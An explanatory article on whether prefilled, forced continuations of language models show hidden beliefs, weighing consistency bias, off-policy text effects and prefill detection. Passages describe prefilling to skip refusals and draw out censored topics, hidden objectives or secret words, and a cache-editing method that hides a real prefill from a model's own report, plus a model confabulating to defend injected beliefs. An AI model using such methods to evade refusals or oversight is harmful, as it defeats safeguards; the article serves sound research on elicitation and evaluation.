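# Confounds in interpreting forced continuations as evidence of model belief

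## What is a forced continuation, and why is it read as evidence of belief?

A forced continuation is the text that a language model produces after somebody else has written part of its side of a conversation. The inserted part is called a prefill. Researchers use prefills to draw out answers that a model does not give to a plain question, and sometimes to find out what it believes. In the typical case, developers train a model to assert something that contradicts what it said before. An experimenter then writes the first words of a reply, and the model completes it with the old answer. This can be read as evidence that the old belief survived and that training only taught the model not to state it.

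The same result has at least three other possible explanations. The model may be keeping its text consistent with words it did not write, reacting to a turn unlike any it would have produced, or writing as some author other than the character its developers trained. All three possibilities arise from how chat models work, which is described next.

### How a chat model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

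Language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and so picks up both facts (most cake recipes set the oven to about 350°F) and the writing styles of many authors. The result, a base model, continues any document in a way that fits the text so far. Post-training then teaches it to answer requests as a particular character, the assistant persona. Developers can later fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples.

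A model receives a conversation as a single string of tokens. A set of formatting rules called the chat template builds this string, using special markers to show where each user and assistant message begins and ends. Anthropic trains its Claude models on alternating user and assistant turns, according to its *Create a Message*. To get a reply, software ends the string with the marker that opens an assistant turn, and the model continues until it produces the marker that closes the turn. Models that reason before answering need further markers. LightLLM is a program that runs open models, and the *Reasoning Parser* section of its manual shows that Qwen3 puts its reasoning between a pair of tags before the answer, while gpt-oss uses separately labelled channels for analysis and final answer.

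The template records which role a passage belongs to, but not who wrote it. A sentence the model generated and the same sentence pasted in by an experimenter become the same tokens and lead to the same probabilities for what comes next. This is why prefilling works. It also means that inserted text can influence the model only through its content, its style and its fit with the rest of the conversation.

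### Where a prefill goes

Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* defines a prefill as text that a developer writes in an assistant message at the end of the request. Research on model behaviour uses the word more widely, for any text that an experimenter places in the assistant's turn and that the model then continues or has to account for. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three placements, using the example of a model that prefers indie games to blockbusters when it has to choose.

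- **In the reasoning.** The experimenter writes the start of the model's working, here a passage warming to the polish of big-budget titles, and breaks off mid-sentence. The model has to go on reasoning before it answers.
- **At the start of the answer.** The experimenter writes roughly the first 25 words of the visible reply, again cut mid-sentence.
- **As an invented earlier turn.** The experimenter writes a complete assistant message in favour of blockbusters, then a user message asking for one final answer. The model replies in a fresh turn.

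A model that has to finish someone else's sentence has few options, because grammar alone rules out most next words, while a model that starts a new message can change course and still sound fluent. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on getting models to disclose hidden objectives, therefore treats the invented turn as a weaker method than a prefilled response, and tested prefilling separately to estimate the difference.

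Text is on-policy if the model generated it in the current context, and off-policy if it came from anywhere else, including from the same model before fine-tuning. (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a system's rule for choosing its next action, which here is its next token.) Every prefill is off-policy by origin, but some are more unusual for the model than others. The model might begin many of its own answers with "The right temperature is", but it would almost never begin one with a paragraph ridiculing the answer it was trained to give. Post-trained models respond to the difference between on-policy and off-policy text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that an instruction-tuned Llama model was more certain of the next token when reading its own responses than when reading other models' responses.

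### Which providers still accept prefills

Companies offer prefilling for practical reasons, such as forcing a reply into a fixed format, and outside researchers depend on it when they cannot download the model. Anthropic has largely withdrawn it. Its interface accepts a prefill only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models, and returns an error on all others. Anthropic has retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms and will retire Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2027. Developers can still write earlier assistant messages, so the invented turn remains available on current models.

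Even there, experimenters can no longer combine an invented history with reasoning that Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Mythos 5.2 really produced. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request to either model fails by default if it changes earlier messages and then sends back the reasoning that followed them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that this is meant to stop outsiders from extracting Claude's encrypted reasoning to train rival models. Developers can still change the earlier messages if they have the affected reasoning removed.

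Other providers still offer the feature. Mistral has a prefix flag and demonstrates it with the opening "The Capital of France is", which the model completes with Paris. DeepSeek has a similar flag in beta, which its *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* uses to make a model begin its reply with Python code. Another field, listed in DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, lets the developer supply the reasoning as well. Alibaba Cloud documents a partial mode for a Qwen coding model. Huawei Cloud supports prefix completion through two template settings: one continues the final message, and the other stops the software from opening a new assistant turn after it.

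Moonshot AI's *Use Kimi API's Partial Mode* describes the same function for Kimi K3, with an added name field. The name counts as part of the prefix and makes the model answer in the voice of a given character, who in the company's example comes from a mobile game. A word or two in the assistant's turn, together with a character description in the instructions, can therefore change who seems to be speaking, and the provider offers this as a feature.

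Experiments on trained assertions require fine-tuning and prefilling the same model. In late 2025, this ruled out the best-known closed systems. *Spilling the Beans* reported that OpenAI's interface did not support prefilled responses and that Anthropic's did not allow fine-tuning. With open weights, the experimenter controls the template and can do both.

### A cake at 450°F

In an invented example, a model says that cakes bake at 350°F (the earlier answer). Developers fine-tune it on question-and-answer pairs in which the assistant says 450°F (the trained assertion), and from then on it gives 450°F to anyone who asks. The temperatures come from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025), which implanted this falsehood among others, but the model, the training and the prefills here are made up.

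A reversion is a forced continuation that gives 350°F. What it takes to produce one depends on the prefill's direction, meaning which answer the inserted text supports.

| Direction | Prefill | Reversion |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the trained assertion | "Cake needs a fierce oven, because strong heat sets the crumb before it can sink. Set the dial to" | "350°F", against the drift of the inserted text |
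| Supports the earlier answer | "Cake needs a gentle oven, because strong heat burns the crust before the middle sets. Set the dial to" | "350°F", in line with the inserted text |
| Neutral | "The temperature for baking a cake is" | "350°F", with no push either way |

Neutral prefills are hard to write because a prefill can favour an answer without stating it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) turned each question into the beginning of a statement and added no new information, which is about as neutral as a prefill gets. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a less neutral opening, "Honestly, the real reason I do this is". It names no reason, but it presupposes that there is a real one and that the model has not yet given it. The equivalent for cakes would be "Honestly, the real temperature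 is", which contains no number but supports the earlier answer by suggesting that 450°F was a pretence.

The reversion rate also depends on how continuations are scored. A continuation may give 450°F and retract it two sentences later, or settle on "somewhere between 350°F and 450°F". Wang and colleagues judged the final position and counted hedging away from the inserted view as a departure from it. Slocum and colleagues discarded ambiguous answers in their tests of implanted facts. Suppose that, of 100 continuations of the prefill supporting 450°F, 40 end on 350°F, 40 end on 450°F and 20 hedge. The reversion rate is 60% if hedges count as reversions, 50% if the scorer discards them and 40% if only a plain "350°F" counts.

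### The argument for hidden belief

We need a working definition of "belief" before we can say that a model has a hidden one. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) counts a model as believing a fact when it behaves as if it does. Slocum and colleagues also require the model to use the fact in related tasks, maintain it when challenged, and represent it internally much as it represents facts from its original training. These definitions allow three descriptions of the fine-tuned cake model.

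- **Hidden belief**, or suppression: training stopped the model from stating 350°F and left the belief in place.
- **Belief revision**: training changed what the model takes to be true, and its statements changed with it.
- **In-between believing**: the model has some of the dispositions that go with believing 450°F and lacks others, so that neither "believes" nor "does not believe" is right.

Slocum and colleagues found a case of the last kind. They trained a model to accept an inverse cube law of gravity. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

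The case for hidden belief grew out of work on refusals. When a model declines a request, it usually does so in its first few words, and a prefill puts the model past that point. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* describes this as bypassing any refusal pattern keyed to the start of a response. *Spilling the Beans* lists earlier successes, including prefills that got the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to discuss political topics it was trained to avoid. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tried to elicit secrets with openings such as "My secret word is:". Applied to the cake model, the reasoning is as follows.

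1. Fine-tuning mainly changed how the model's answers open.
2. A prefill takes the place of the opening and otherwise leaves the model working as usual. *The second rival attacks this step: a turn full of off-policy text may itself change how the model behaves.*
3. Past the opening, the temperature that the model writes depends on what it learned about cakes. *The consistency explanation attacks this step: the temperature may depend on the wording of the prefill.*
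4. The author of the continuation is the assistant persona, whose answers the training was meant to change. *The other-author explanation attacks this step: the inserted words may have called up a different character.*
5. The continuation gives 350°F.
6. So the assistant still takes 350°F to be true, and training suppressed only the statement of it.

The first step has its own weakness, because the success of prefills against refusals supports the cake argument less than it seems to. A refusal is a short, generic move at the start of a reply, so a prefill that skips the opening also skips the refusal. But "450°F" is the content of the answer and can appear in the first sentence or the fifth, so the number may still come after the prefill.

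Still, training may well affect some continuations more than others. Suppose that 98% of the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers give 450°F immediately, and that the other 2% begin with a remark about burnt crusts, after which the model gives 350°F half the time. Someone who asks the question without a prefill sees 350°F in 1% of answers, while someone who prefills the remark sees it in 50%. The model is the same in both cases. The prefill only starts it on a path that it seldom takes by itself and that the training examples may never have covered. Steps 2 to 4 have to establish whether giving the old answer on that path amounts to a belief.

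### What a reversion is worth as evidence

A reversion supports hidden belief only as far as it is likelier under hidden belief than under the rivals. The measure of this is a likelihood ratio:

**likelihood ratio = P(reversion | hidden belief) ÷ P(reversion | rival explanation)**

The updated odds of hidden belief are the prior odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

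Hidden belief and its rival explanations can be true together. A model might keep its old belief and still write 350°F only because the prefill pointed that way. The denominator should therefore describe a model in which training did change the belief and the rival mechanism produces the reversion.

Invented figures show how much the direction of the prefill matters. Suppose that, after the prefill about the gentle oven, the model reverts 90% of the time if it has a hidden belief and 85% of the time if it is merely keeping consistent with the inserted text. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a reversion raises the probability of hidden belief from 50% to only 51%, even though the reversion rate is high. Suppose the rates for the prefill about the fierce oven are 30% under hidden belief and 2% under consistency. The ratio is then 15, and one reversion raises the probability from 50% to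 94%. That result counts only against the consistency explanation, since a model reacting to strange text, or writing as another author, might also revert quite often at the fierce oven.

The same standard applies to evidence gathered without prefills. Slocum and colleagues told models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. Models that held the false fact only because a prompt had supplied it gave it up far more often, and the researchers concluded that their underlying belief had not changed. That drop alone would be weak evidence, because the instruction strongly encourages the old answer. It is stronger evidence because models fine-tuned on documents that treated the fact as true barely changed their answers when given the same instruction.

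## Is the model only keeping consistent with words it did not write?

In most documents, a sentence does not contradict the one before it. A model may therefore treat anything already in its own turn as settled, including words an experimenter put there. On this view, the cake model writes 350°F after a remark about gentle ovens only because that temperature fits the remark.

Muru Zhang and colleagues showed a similar effect in 2024 with mistakes that models make on their own. After a model makes a false statement, its next words often agree with the mistake, so hallucinations can snowball. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) attributes this to a general failure to correct text in the assistant's turn, and measures that failure by inserting errors. Inserted errors are a kind of prefill, so the results are directly relevant to forced continuations.

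### What consistency predicts for each direction

A simple formula helps to separate the pull of the prefill from the model's own lean. If P is the probability that a continuation gives 350°F, its log-odds are log(P ÷ (1 − P)), and we can write them as a sum:

**log-odds of 350°F = b + c × d**

Here b is the model's lean when the prefill is neutral, and c is the strength of the pull towards consistency. The variable d is the direction of the prefill, which is +1 if the prefill supports the earlier answer, −1 if it supports the trained assertion and 0 if it is neutral. The table uses invented values, with c = 4 in both columns.

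| Direction of the prefill | Reversions if training changed the belief (b = −3) | Reversions if the belief is hidden (b = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the earlier answer | 73% | 99% |
| Neutral | 5% | 73% |
| Supports the trained assertion | 0.1% | 5% |

A prefill that leans towards 350°F produces reversions in 73% of continuations from a model that no longer holds the old belief. A prefill that supports 450°F cuts the reversion rate to 5% in the model that still holds the old belief, and an experimenter could easily mistake this for a successful change of belief.

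Consistency with a neutral prefill predicts neither a high rate nor a low one, so something else must explain the gap between 5% and 73%. Hidden belief is one candidate, but an odd-looking turn or a change of author could also shift b. Consistency is a poor explanation only for reversions that go against the prefill, as in the fierce oven example.

Even after a neutral prefill, the model can still be keeping consistent with words it wrote itself. Suppose it had a 5% chance of writing 350°F and happened to do so. It will probably go on to explain why 350°F is right, because that fits the number it has just written. A long, confident defence of the answer therefore adds little evidence beyond the number itself. How often the number appears across many samples is better evidence than one persuasive continuation.

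### The same error in two places

Experiments can test how strong the pull is in real models. Tsui gave models a question and put a wrong answer either in the assistant's turn, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model answered in a new turn. One question was 1 + 1, with the inserted sentence "The answer is 3." The model ended its message after that sentence when it was in the assistant's turn, but replied that the answer was 2 when it was in the user's message.

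The benchmark contains 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems in which GPT-4.1 wrote a mistake into the solution, and 448 problems with genuine mistakes from model-written solutions. A model succeeds if it ends on the correct answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion of successes that disappears when the error moves into the assistant's turn:

**blind spot = 1 − P(correct | error in the assistant's turn) ÷ P(correct | error in the user's turn)**

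Claude Sonnet 4, for example, reached the right answer to the trivial questions 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when it was in the assistant's turn. Its blind spot on those questions is 1 − 0.427 ÷ 0.997 = 0.572, or 57.2%. The division corrects for problems the model cannot solve, which it would fail in both conditions, so the blind spot measures only the failure to use knowledge the model demonstrably has.

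Across 14 open models answering without a reasoning mode, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Over the three sets of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 41.4% and Claude 3.5 Haiku 52.5%. Individual models differed widely. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning switched off corrected 0.4%. An experimenter therefore cannot use a published value of c from another model, and has to measure it in the model whose reversions are being studied.

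These results are most relevant to prefills that support the trained assertion. Many of the models failed to correct the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, even though they had not been trained to assert it. A model that still believes 350°F is correct could likewise leave 450°F uncorrected, so its failure to revert is weak evidence that its belief has changed. The benchmark is less informative about false reversions, because none of its models had learned to assert something new. But if inserted text can make a model stick to an answer as plainly wrong as 3, it can presumably make the cake model stick to 350°F.

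The 64.5% figure applies to inserted errors, which the models did not write themselves. Tsui also took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and moved them into the user's message. The models then caught 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the errors. This is only a lower bound on the blind spot for on-policy text, because the models may not have known enough to catch many of the remaining errors. Prefills are off-policy, so the inserted errors are the closer comparison.

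### Why models leave errors standing

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used in post-training. People who write example answers polish them, so they seldom leave in a mistake followed by its correction. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in several common fine-tuning datasets. The median answer contained none in the ordinary datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets of reasoning traces.

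To test this, Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Most of the reduction came from the model correcting more errors in the assistant's turn. On the trivial questions, its success rate on those errors rose from 13.6% to 61.9%. Its success rate on errors in the user's message fell from 79.7% to 67.8%, which also narrowed the gap. Over 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical sources, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correcting errors.

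This matters for experiments on trained assertions because fine-tuning can also strengthen the model's tendency to leave text uncorrected. Training on thousands of short, clean answers of 450°F could do this, since none of them contain self-correction. The pull measured before fine-tuning may then underestimate the pull in the fine-tuned model.

Tsui also looked for the effect in the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which are the numbers a model computes as it processes each token. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the assistant's turn and once with it in the user's turn, then subtracted the user-turn activations from the assistant-turn activations and averaged the differences. Tsui calls this average the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of it while the model processes an error in its own turn moves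 the activations towards what they would be if the error were in the user's message.

With a multiple of 3, Llama's success rate on the school mathematics problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%. A random direction of the same size left it at 1.9%. A direction computed on these problems also increased corrections on the other two sets, except in one case where Qwen had little room to improve. At a multiple of 5, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before correcting the error, as if it were replying to a user. The way a model represents conversational role therefore partly controls whether it corrects an error, but this does not account for the whole gap, since Llama's success rate was 65.2% when the error was in the user's message.

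Tsui limits the claim to conversational role, not authorship. Moving an error into the user's message changes who appears to have written it, but also gives the model a new turn to fill. When the error is in its own turn, the model can leave it uncorrected by simply stopping, as happened with 1 + 1. In a new turn it has to write something, and a comment on the error is an obvious choice. Some of the blind spot may therefore come from the error's position in the conversation and have little to do with the model's commitment to its own words.

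Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical cause for the blind spot. They multiply the matrices that describe how a small change in the model's internal state at one step affects the next, then take the product's spectral radius ρ, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. According to their theory, the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because errors then do not die out. A word such as "Wait" should restore correction if the relative size of its effect, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ).

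The argument has serious gaps. The proof of the threshold derives the opposite inequality, with κ below that value. When ρ is 1 or more, where the blind spot is supposed to occur, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word would pass it. Petrova and Vejsiu explain the success of "Wait" using a ρ of 0.95, but their theory predicts no blind spot at that value. They also treat an error in the user's message as fixed tokens and an error in the assistant's turn as a disturbance of the internal state, although in Tsui's benchmark the experimenter inserted both as fixed tokens. The theory therefore gives no good reason to expect the pull in prefilled text.

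### Does it matter whose answer it is?

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, kept the position constant and varied whether the model could see its first answer. They asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. A second message invited the model to answer again and described advice from a fictitious language model, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or had its answer blanked out. The conversation either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

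The model changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed it. In every condition, the model gave its final answer in a new turn, so neither grammar nor the chance to stop early can explain the difference.

The researchers then told the model that the first answer had come from a different language model of similar size. The rates were 31.3% with the answer hidden and 33.2% with it visible, which is not a significant difference. The role swap lacks this control. If any visible answer acted as an anchor, the effect should have survived the change of label. It disappeared, so an answer seems to anchor the model only when it is presented as the model's own.

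For prefills, this suggests that the pull depends on the model treating the inserted text as its own, and that it should weaken if the model learns otherwise. The evidence for this is limited, because the label experiment used two-option questions, and a model told that someone else wrote an answer may treat that as a cue to disagree. A full design needs both the role swap and the authorship label, because each changes something the other does not.

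In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues came closer to a prefill by replacing the model's answer with a wrong one and presenting it as the model's own. The model had to pick the even number out of two, a task it always got right by itself. It abandoned the false answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. So the model was not just copying what it saw, and a visible answer influences it much less when it can easily tell that the answer is wrong. Still, in about a quarter of cases it kept an obviously wrong answer that it had not given.

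The advice itself also had a strong effect. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 39.2% of the time if it could see that answer and 85.0% of the time if the answer was hidden. With the answer hidden, its confidence fell about 2.6 times as far as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. An experimenter who uses an invented earlier turn therefore has to word the next user message carefully, because a question that implies doubt about 450°F could make the model switch back to 350°F regardless of what it believed.

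### Reasoning models correct themselves more often

Much of this evidence comes from models that answer immediately. In models that reason first, Tsui found a small and sometimes negative blind spot, where negative means that the model corrected errors slightly more often when they appeared in its own turn. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning traces, had a blind spot of 11.3% on the trivial questions, −3.1% on the school mathematics and −5.0% on the errors from model-written solutions. Reasoning can also make a large difference with the same weights. With an error in its turn, Qwen3-14B averaged 11.7% correct answers with reasoning off and 84.3% with it on.

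Work from 2026 also found that reasoning models often recover. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) cut off correct reasoning from nine open models at five different points, altered it, for instance by adding a wrong step or an invented fact, and had the same model continue eight times. In most settings, nearly all problems still ended with a correct answer in at least five of the eight attempts. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports that models often give a correct final answer after errors in their reasoning.

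The wording of the inserted text affected accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, which kept the content but removed many of the hesitations. About 15% of sentences in these models' reasoning normally express doubt, but only about 8% did after the paraphrase. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including the insertion of false facts. A confident, well-edited prefill may therefore influence a model more than a hesitant one with the same content.

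*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) restarted models at points between 10% and 90% of the way through a wrong solution, and accuracy fell as the wrong stretch got longer.

Reasoning can also make an intrusion look more natural by supplying a plausible excuse for it. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), a small reasoning model was asked for a haiku about a quark, and the researchers injected the concept of an antibiotic. In its reasoning, the model described a correction the user had never made, and it then wrote a haiku about antibiotics. The same could happen with an oven temperature.

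The recoveries may not carry over to trained assertions, because most of these tests use problems that a model can work out again. An arithmetic mistake conflicts with the next line of working, but a model can't work out from a cake recipe that the oven should be at 350°F. It has to recall the number, and training has altered what it recalls. Kumaran and colleagues' latitude questions also depend on memory, and on those they found the same bias towards a visible answer in o1-preview, an early reasoning model. A reasoning mode may therefore not remove this bias for factual claims.

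### Can "Wait" cause a reversion by itself?

Reasoning models often begin a correction with "Wait". Tsui added this word after the error in the assistant's turn for models without a reasoning mode, which reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The table gives the average share of correct final answers.

| Placement of the error | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Model-written solutions |
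|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Assistant's turn, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Assistant's turn, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Assistant's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

"Wait" hardly moved the activations along the conversational-role direction. The shift was equivalent to a multiple of 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, compared with the multiple of 3 used in the steering experiment. So "Wait" probably does not work by making the model treat the error as someone else's. Tsui suggests that the models learned in pretraining that reconsideration tends to follow such words.

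That makes "Wait" a risky way to end a prefill. Suppose the inserted text is "Set the dial to 450°F. Wait," and the model continues with 350°F. It may be correcting a claim it takes to be false, or it may be writing the change of mind that usually follows "Wait." In the second case it needs a different temperature, and the earlier answer is an obvious candidate. Tsui added the word only after errors, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often it would make a model abandon a correct answer.

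In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of the open model OLMo-3 7B by inserting either "Wait," or the neutral word "Next," after correct steps in mathematical reasoning. In the final version, trained by reinforcement learning, an automated judge counted revisions of the correct step in 20.8% of continuations after "Wait," and 5.5% after "Next,". In the version before that training, the figures were 11.7% and 5.0%.

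The judge agreed poorly with human annotators and detected only 26.8% of the revisions they identified, so these numbers are less worrying than they would be from a reliable judge. A different automatic measure, which looked for changed values, found no difference between the two words, but it was even less reliable. Another model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes it flagged. Kou and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

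The evidence from final answers is more reassuring. Von Recum and colleagues added "Wait" after a correct step that another model had written, in logic problems that all their models could solve. The share of problems with a correct majority changed by between −0.04 and +0.57 percentage points, depending on where in the reasoning the word appeared. If "Wait" did cause the models to reconsider, they still nearly always reached the right answer. This fits *Oops, Wait* (2026), which found that the word introduces checks of a finished answer as well as revisions of a wrong one. But the models in the logic experiment could redo the reasoning, while the cake model cannot rederive a remembered temperature.

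Whether the model or the experimenter supplies the word also matters. In another test, Kou and colleagues had the same final version of OLMo-3 continue from reasoning with and without an arithmetic error. It wrote "wait" within two sentences after 73.7% of the faulty passages and 25.4% of the sound ones. An unprompted "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model has detected a problem, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.9, but a "Wait" inserted by the experimenter is not, because it appears whether or not the model has detected anything.

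The same caution applies to longer phrases and to the start of a reply. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that opening a model's response with "Wait a minute" can make it object more often to users' false statements. Researchers need to test any such phrase on facts that the fine-tuning did not cover. If "Wait" makes the cake model replace a correct boiling point for water 15% of the time, a 15% reversion rate after "450°F. Wait," is not evidence of a hidden belief about cakes.

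## How does a model's output change when its turn contains text it would not have written?

The consistency explanation depends on a prefill's content, while the second rival explanation depends on how unusual the prefill is. If the cake model's training examples never included a turn that opens with a remark about burnt crusts, the training may have less effect on what the model writes after such an opening, for reasons unrelated to belief.

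This could happen in two ways. Strange text might make the model less certain of whatever comes next, so that 350°F gains probability along with every other alternative. Or fine-tuning might have changed the model's answers only on inputs that resemble the training data, leaving the old answers unchanged elsewhere. There is good direct evidence that models become less certain, but only the second can easily explain a model that reverts to its old answer most of the time.

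### Models are more certain after their own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey, in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured certainty with output entropy:

**H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)**

p(v) is the model's probability that the next token is v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With natural logarithms, H is measured in nats. H is 0 when one token has probability 1, and about 0.69 nats when two tokens each have probability 0.5.

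In one experiment, five instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B) answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. One model's text being easier to predict would not explain this result, because all five models should then have had their lowest entropy on that model's text.

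The researchers reported that on-policy entropy was three to four times lower than off-policy entropy across model families and sizes, but the gap depends heavily on which texts are compared. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text, but that comparison also changes the genre and removes the chat template. When the off-policy text was answers from other chat models, which are closer to a typical prefill, the gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of around 70 billion parameters.

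Llama's entropy was lowest when its own answers appeared in the assistant's turn, and higher when the same answers appeared in the user's turn or without a template. The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on its own text as on other models' text, so the gap between the two comes from post-training. The gap also grows with model size, and models of about 2 billion parameters showed essentially none. A prefill experiment on a very small model may therefore miss an effect that matters in a large one.

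Checkpoints from each stage of OLMo-3 32B's post-training show when the gap appears. The base model had no gap. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, the gap appeared only in the assistant's turn. In the other two formats, the model was less certain on its own text than on other models' text. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, extended the gap to all three formats, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks widened it. The first two stages use text that the model did not generate during training, so a model can become more certain after its own text without having trained on it.

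The effect also occurs with personas other than the default assistant. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama write under eight personas and then read each text under all eight. Entropy was lowest when the writing and reading personas matched, especially when both were the default assistant. A prefill in an unfamiliar voice may therefore both raise entropy and suggest a different author, which makes it hard to tell which of the two explains a change in the output.

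### How one surprising token changes the next prediction

A model might register that text is foreign by how badly it predicted each token. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it before seeing it. To test whether surprise affects entropy, the researchers fixed a context, recorded the entropy H of the model's prediction, appended one token chosen from that prediction, and recorded the entropy H′ of the next prediction. They repeated this with tokens ranging from the most likely to quite unlikely ones, and fitted a line:

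**(H′ − H) ÷ H ≈ a × (S − H) ÷ H + β**

The left side is the relative change in entropy. On the right, S − H is the excess surprise. H is also the average surprise of a token drawn from the model's own prediction, so S − H is zero when the token's surprise equals that average. The sensitivity a is how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise, and β is the relative change in entropy when S − H is zero.

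The sensitivity was similar for the instruction-tuned model in chat, the same model on web text, and the base model on web text. The intercept β was close to zero in the two web conditions and strongly negative in chat. In chat, the model's entropy therefore falls even when the tokens are about as surprising as its predictions imply, as its own tokens are on average.

To illustrate the effect of a prefilled token with invented values, suppose H = 0.5 nats, a = 0.3 and β = −0.2. If the model gave the token a probability of 80%, the token's surprise is 0.22 nats, and entropy falls to about 0.32 nats. If the model gave it 2%, the surprise is 3.9 nats, and entropy rises to about 1.42 nats. The equation covers only one appended token, so it does not describe how the effects of a 25-word prefill add up.

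The researchers also found causal evidence. Some patterns in Llama's activations track how surprising the latest token is. Pushing the activations towards high surprise raised output entropy, and pushing them towards low surprise lowered it. Other patterns track entropy itself, but pushing the activations along those patterns changed entropy by only 0.04 nats in chat.

### A prefill about haggis

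Even text a model wrote itself can be off-policy in a new context. Asvin G. and Lindsey prompted Llama with requests that left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." Over 50 samples per prompt, the instruction-tuned model settled on far fewer topics than the base model. This suggests that the instruction-tuned model has largely chosen a topic before it writes its first word.

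They then asked the same model to describe haggis, and kept the first few tokens of its answer, "Haggis is", as a prefill. This opening is what the model would write when asked to describe haggis, but after the open request it usually conflicts with the food the model would otherwise have named. They compared the two conditions in eight subject areas, including sports, philosophers and inventions, and measured entropy from the 6th to the 300th token. In every area, the continuation had higher entropy after the open request.

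The room an open request leaves for variety cannot fully explain the difference, because the base model showed the opposite pattern, with lower entropy after the open request. This suggests that a fluent opening in the cake model's own style may still disrupt its output if the opening leads away from the answer the model was about to give.

### Explicit reports use a different mechanism

Llama can also report some prefills when asked. The researchers told it there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the start of its response, and asked it to answer the question and then say whether this had happened. They wanted to know whether its verdict depends on the same signal as the rise in entropy.

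As a model reads, it stores numbers called keys and values for each token in a cache, and it retrieves information from this cache when processing later tokens. The researchers used two methods to overwrite the cached entries for the user's message with entries from a different message, while leaving the text unchanged.

- **Creating a false alarm.** Llama freely chose a food and wrote about it. The researchers then replaced the cache entries for the open request with those for the request about haggis. In all eight subject areas, they could make Llama report a prefill that had never happened, although in some areas only when they made the switch at particular points.
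- **Hiding a real prefill.** Llama received the open request and a prefill about haggis. Replacing the cache entries with those for the haggis request made the prefill fit. They tested this in the five areas where Llama reliably detected short prefills. Its probability of reporting one had been between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The switch worked even when the researchers made it after Llama had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. Llama therefore seems to compare the intended topic with the actual text when it produces a verdict. The researchers also split the change caused by the switch into a part along the entropy and surprise patterns and a remainder. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the full effect.

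So a model that fails to report a prefill may still be responding to it, and asking the model is no substitute for measuring its output. (Benchmarks of prefill detection come in the next section.)

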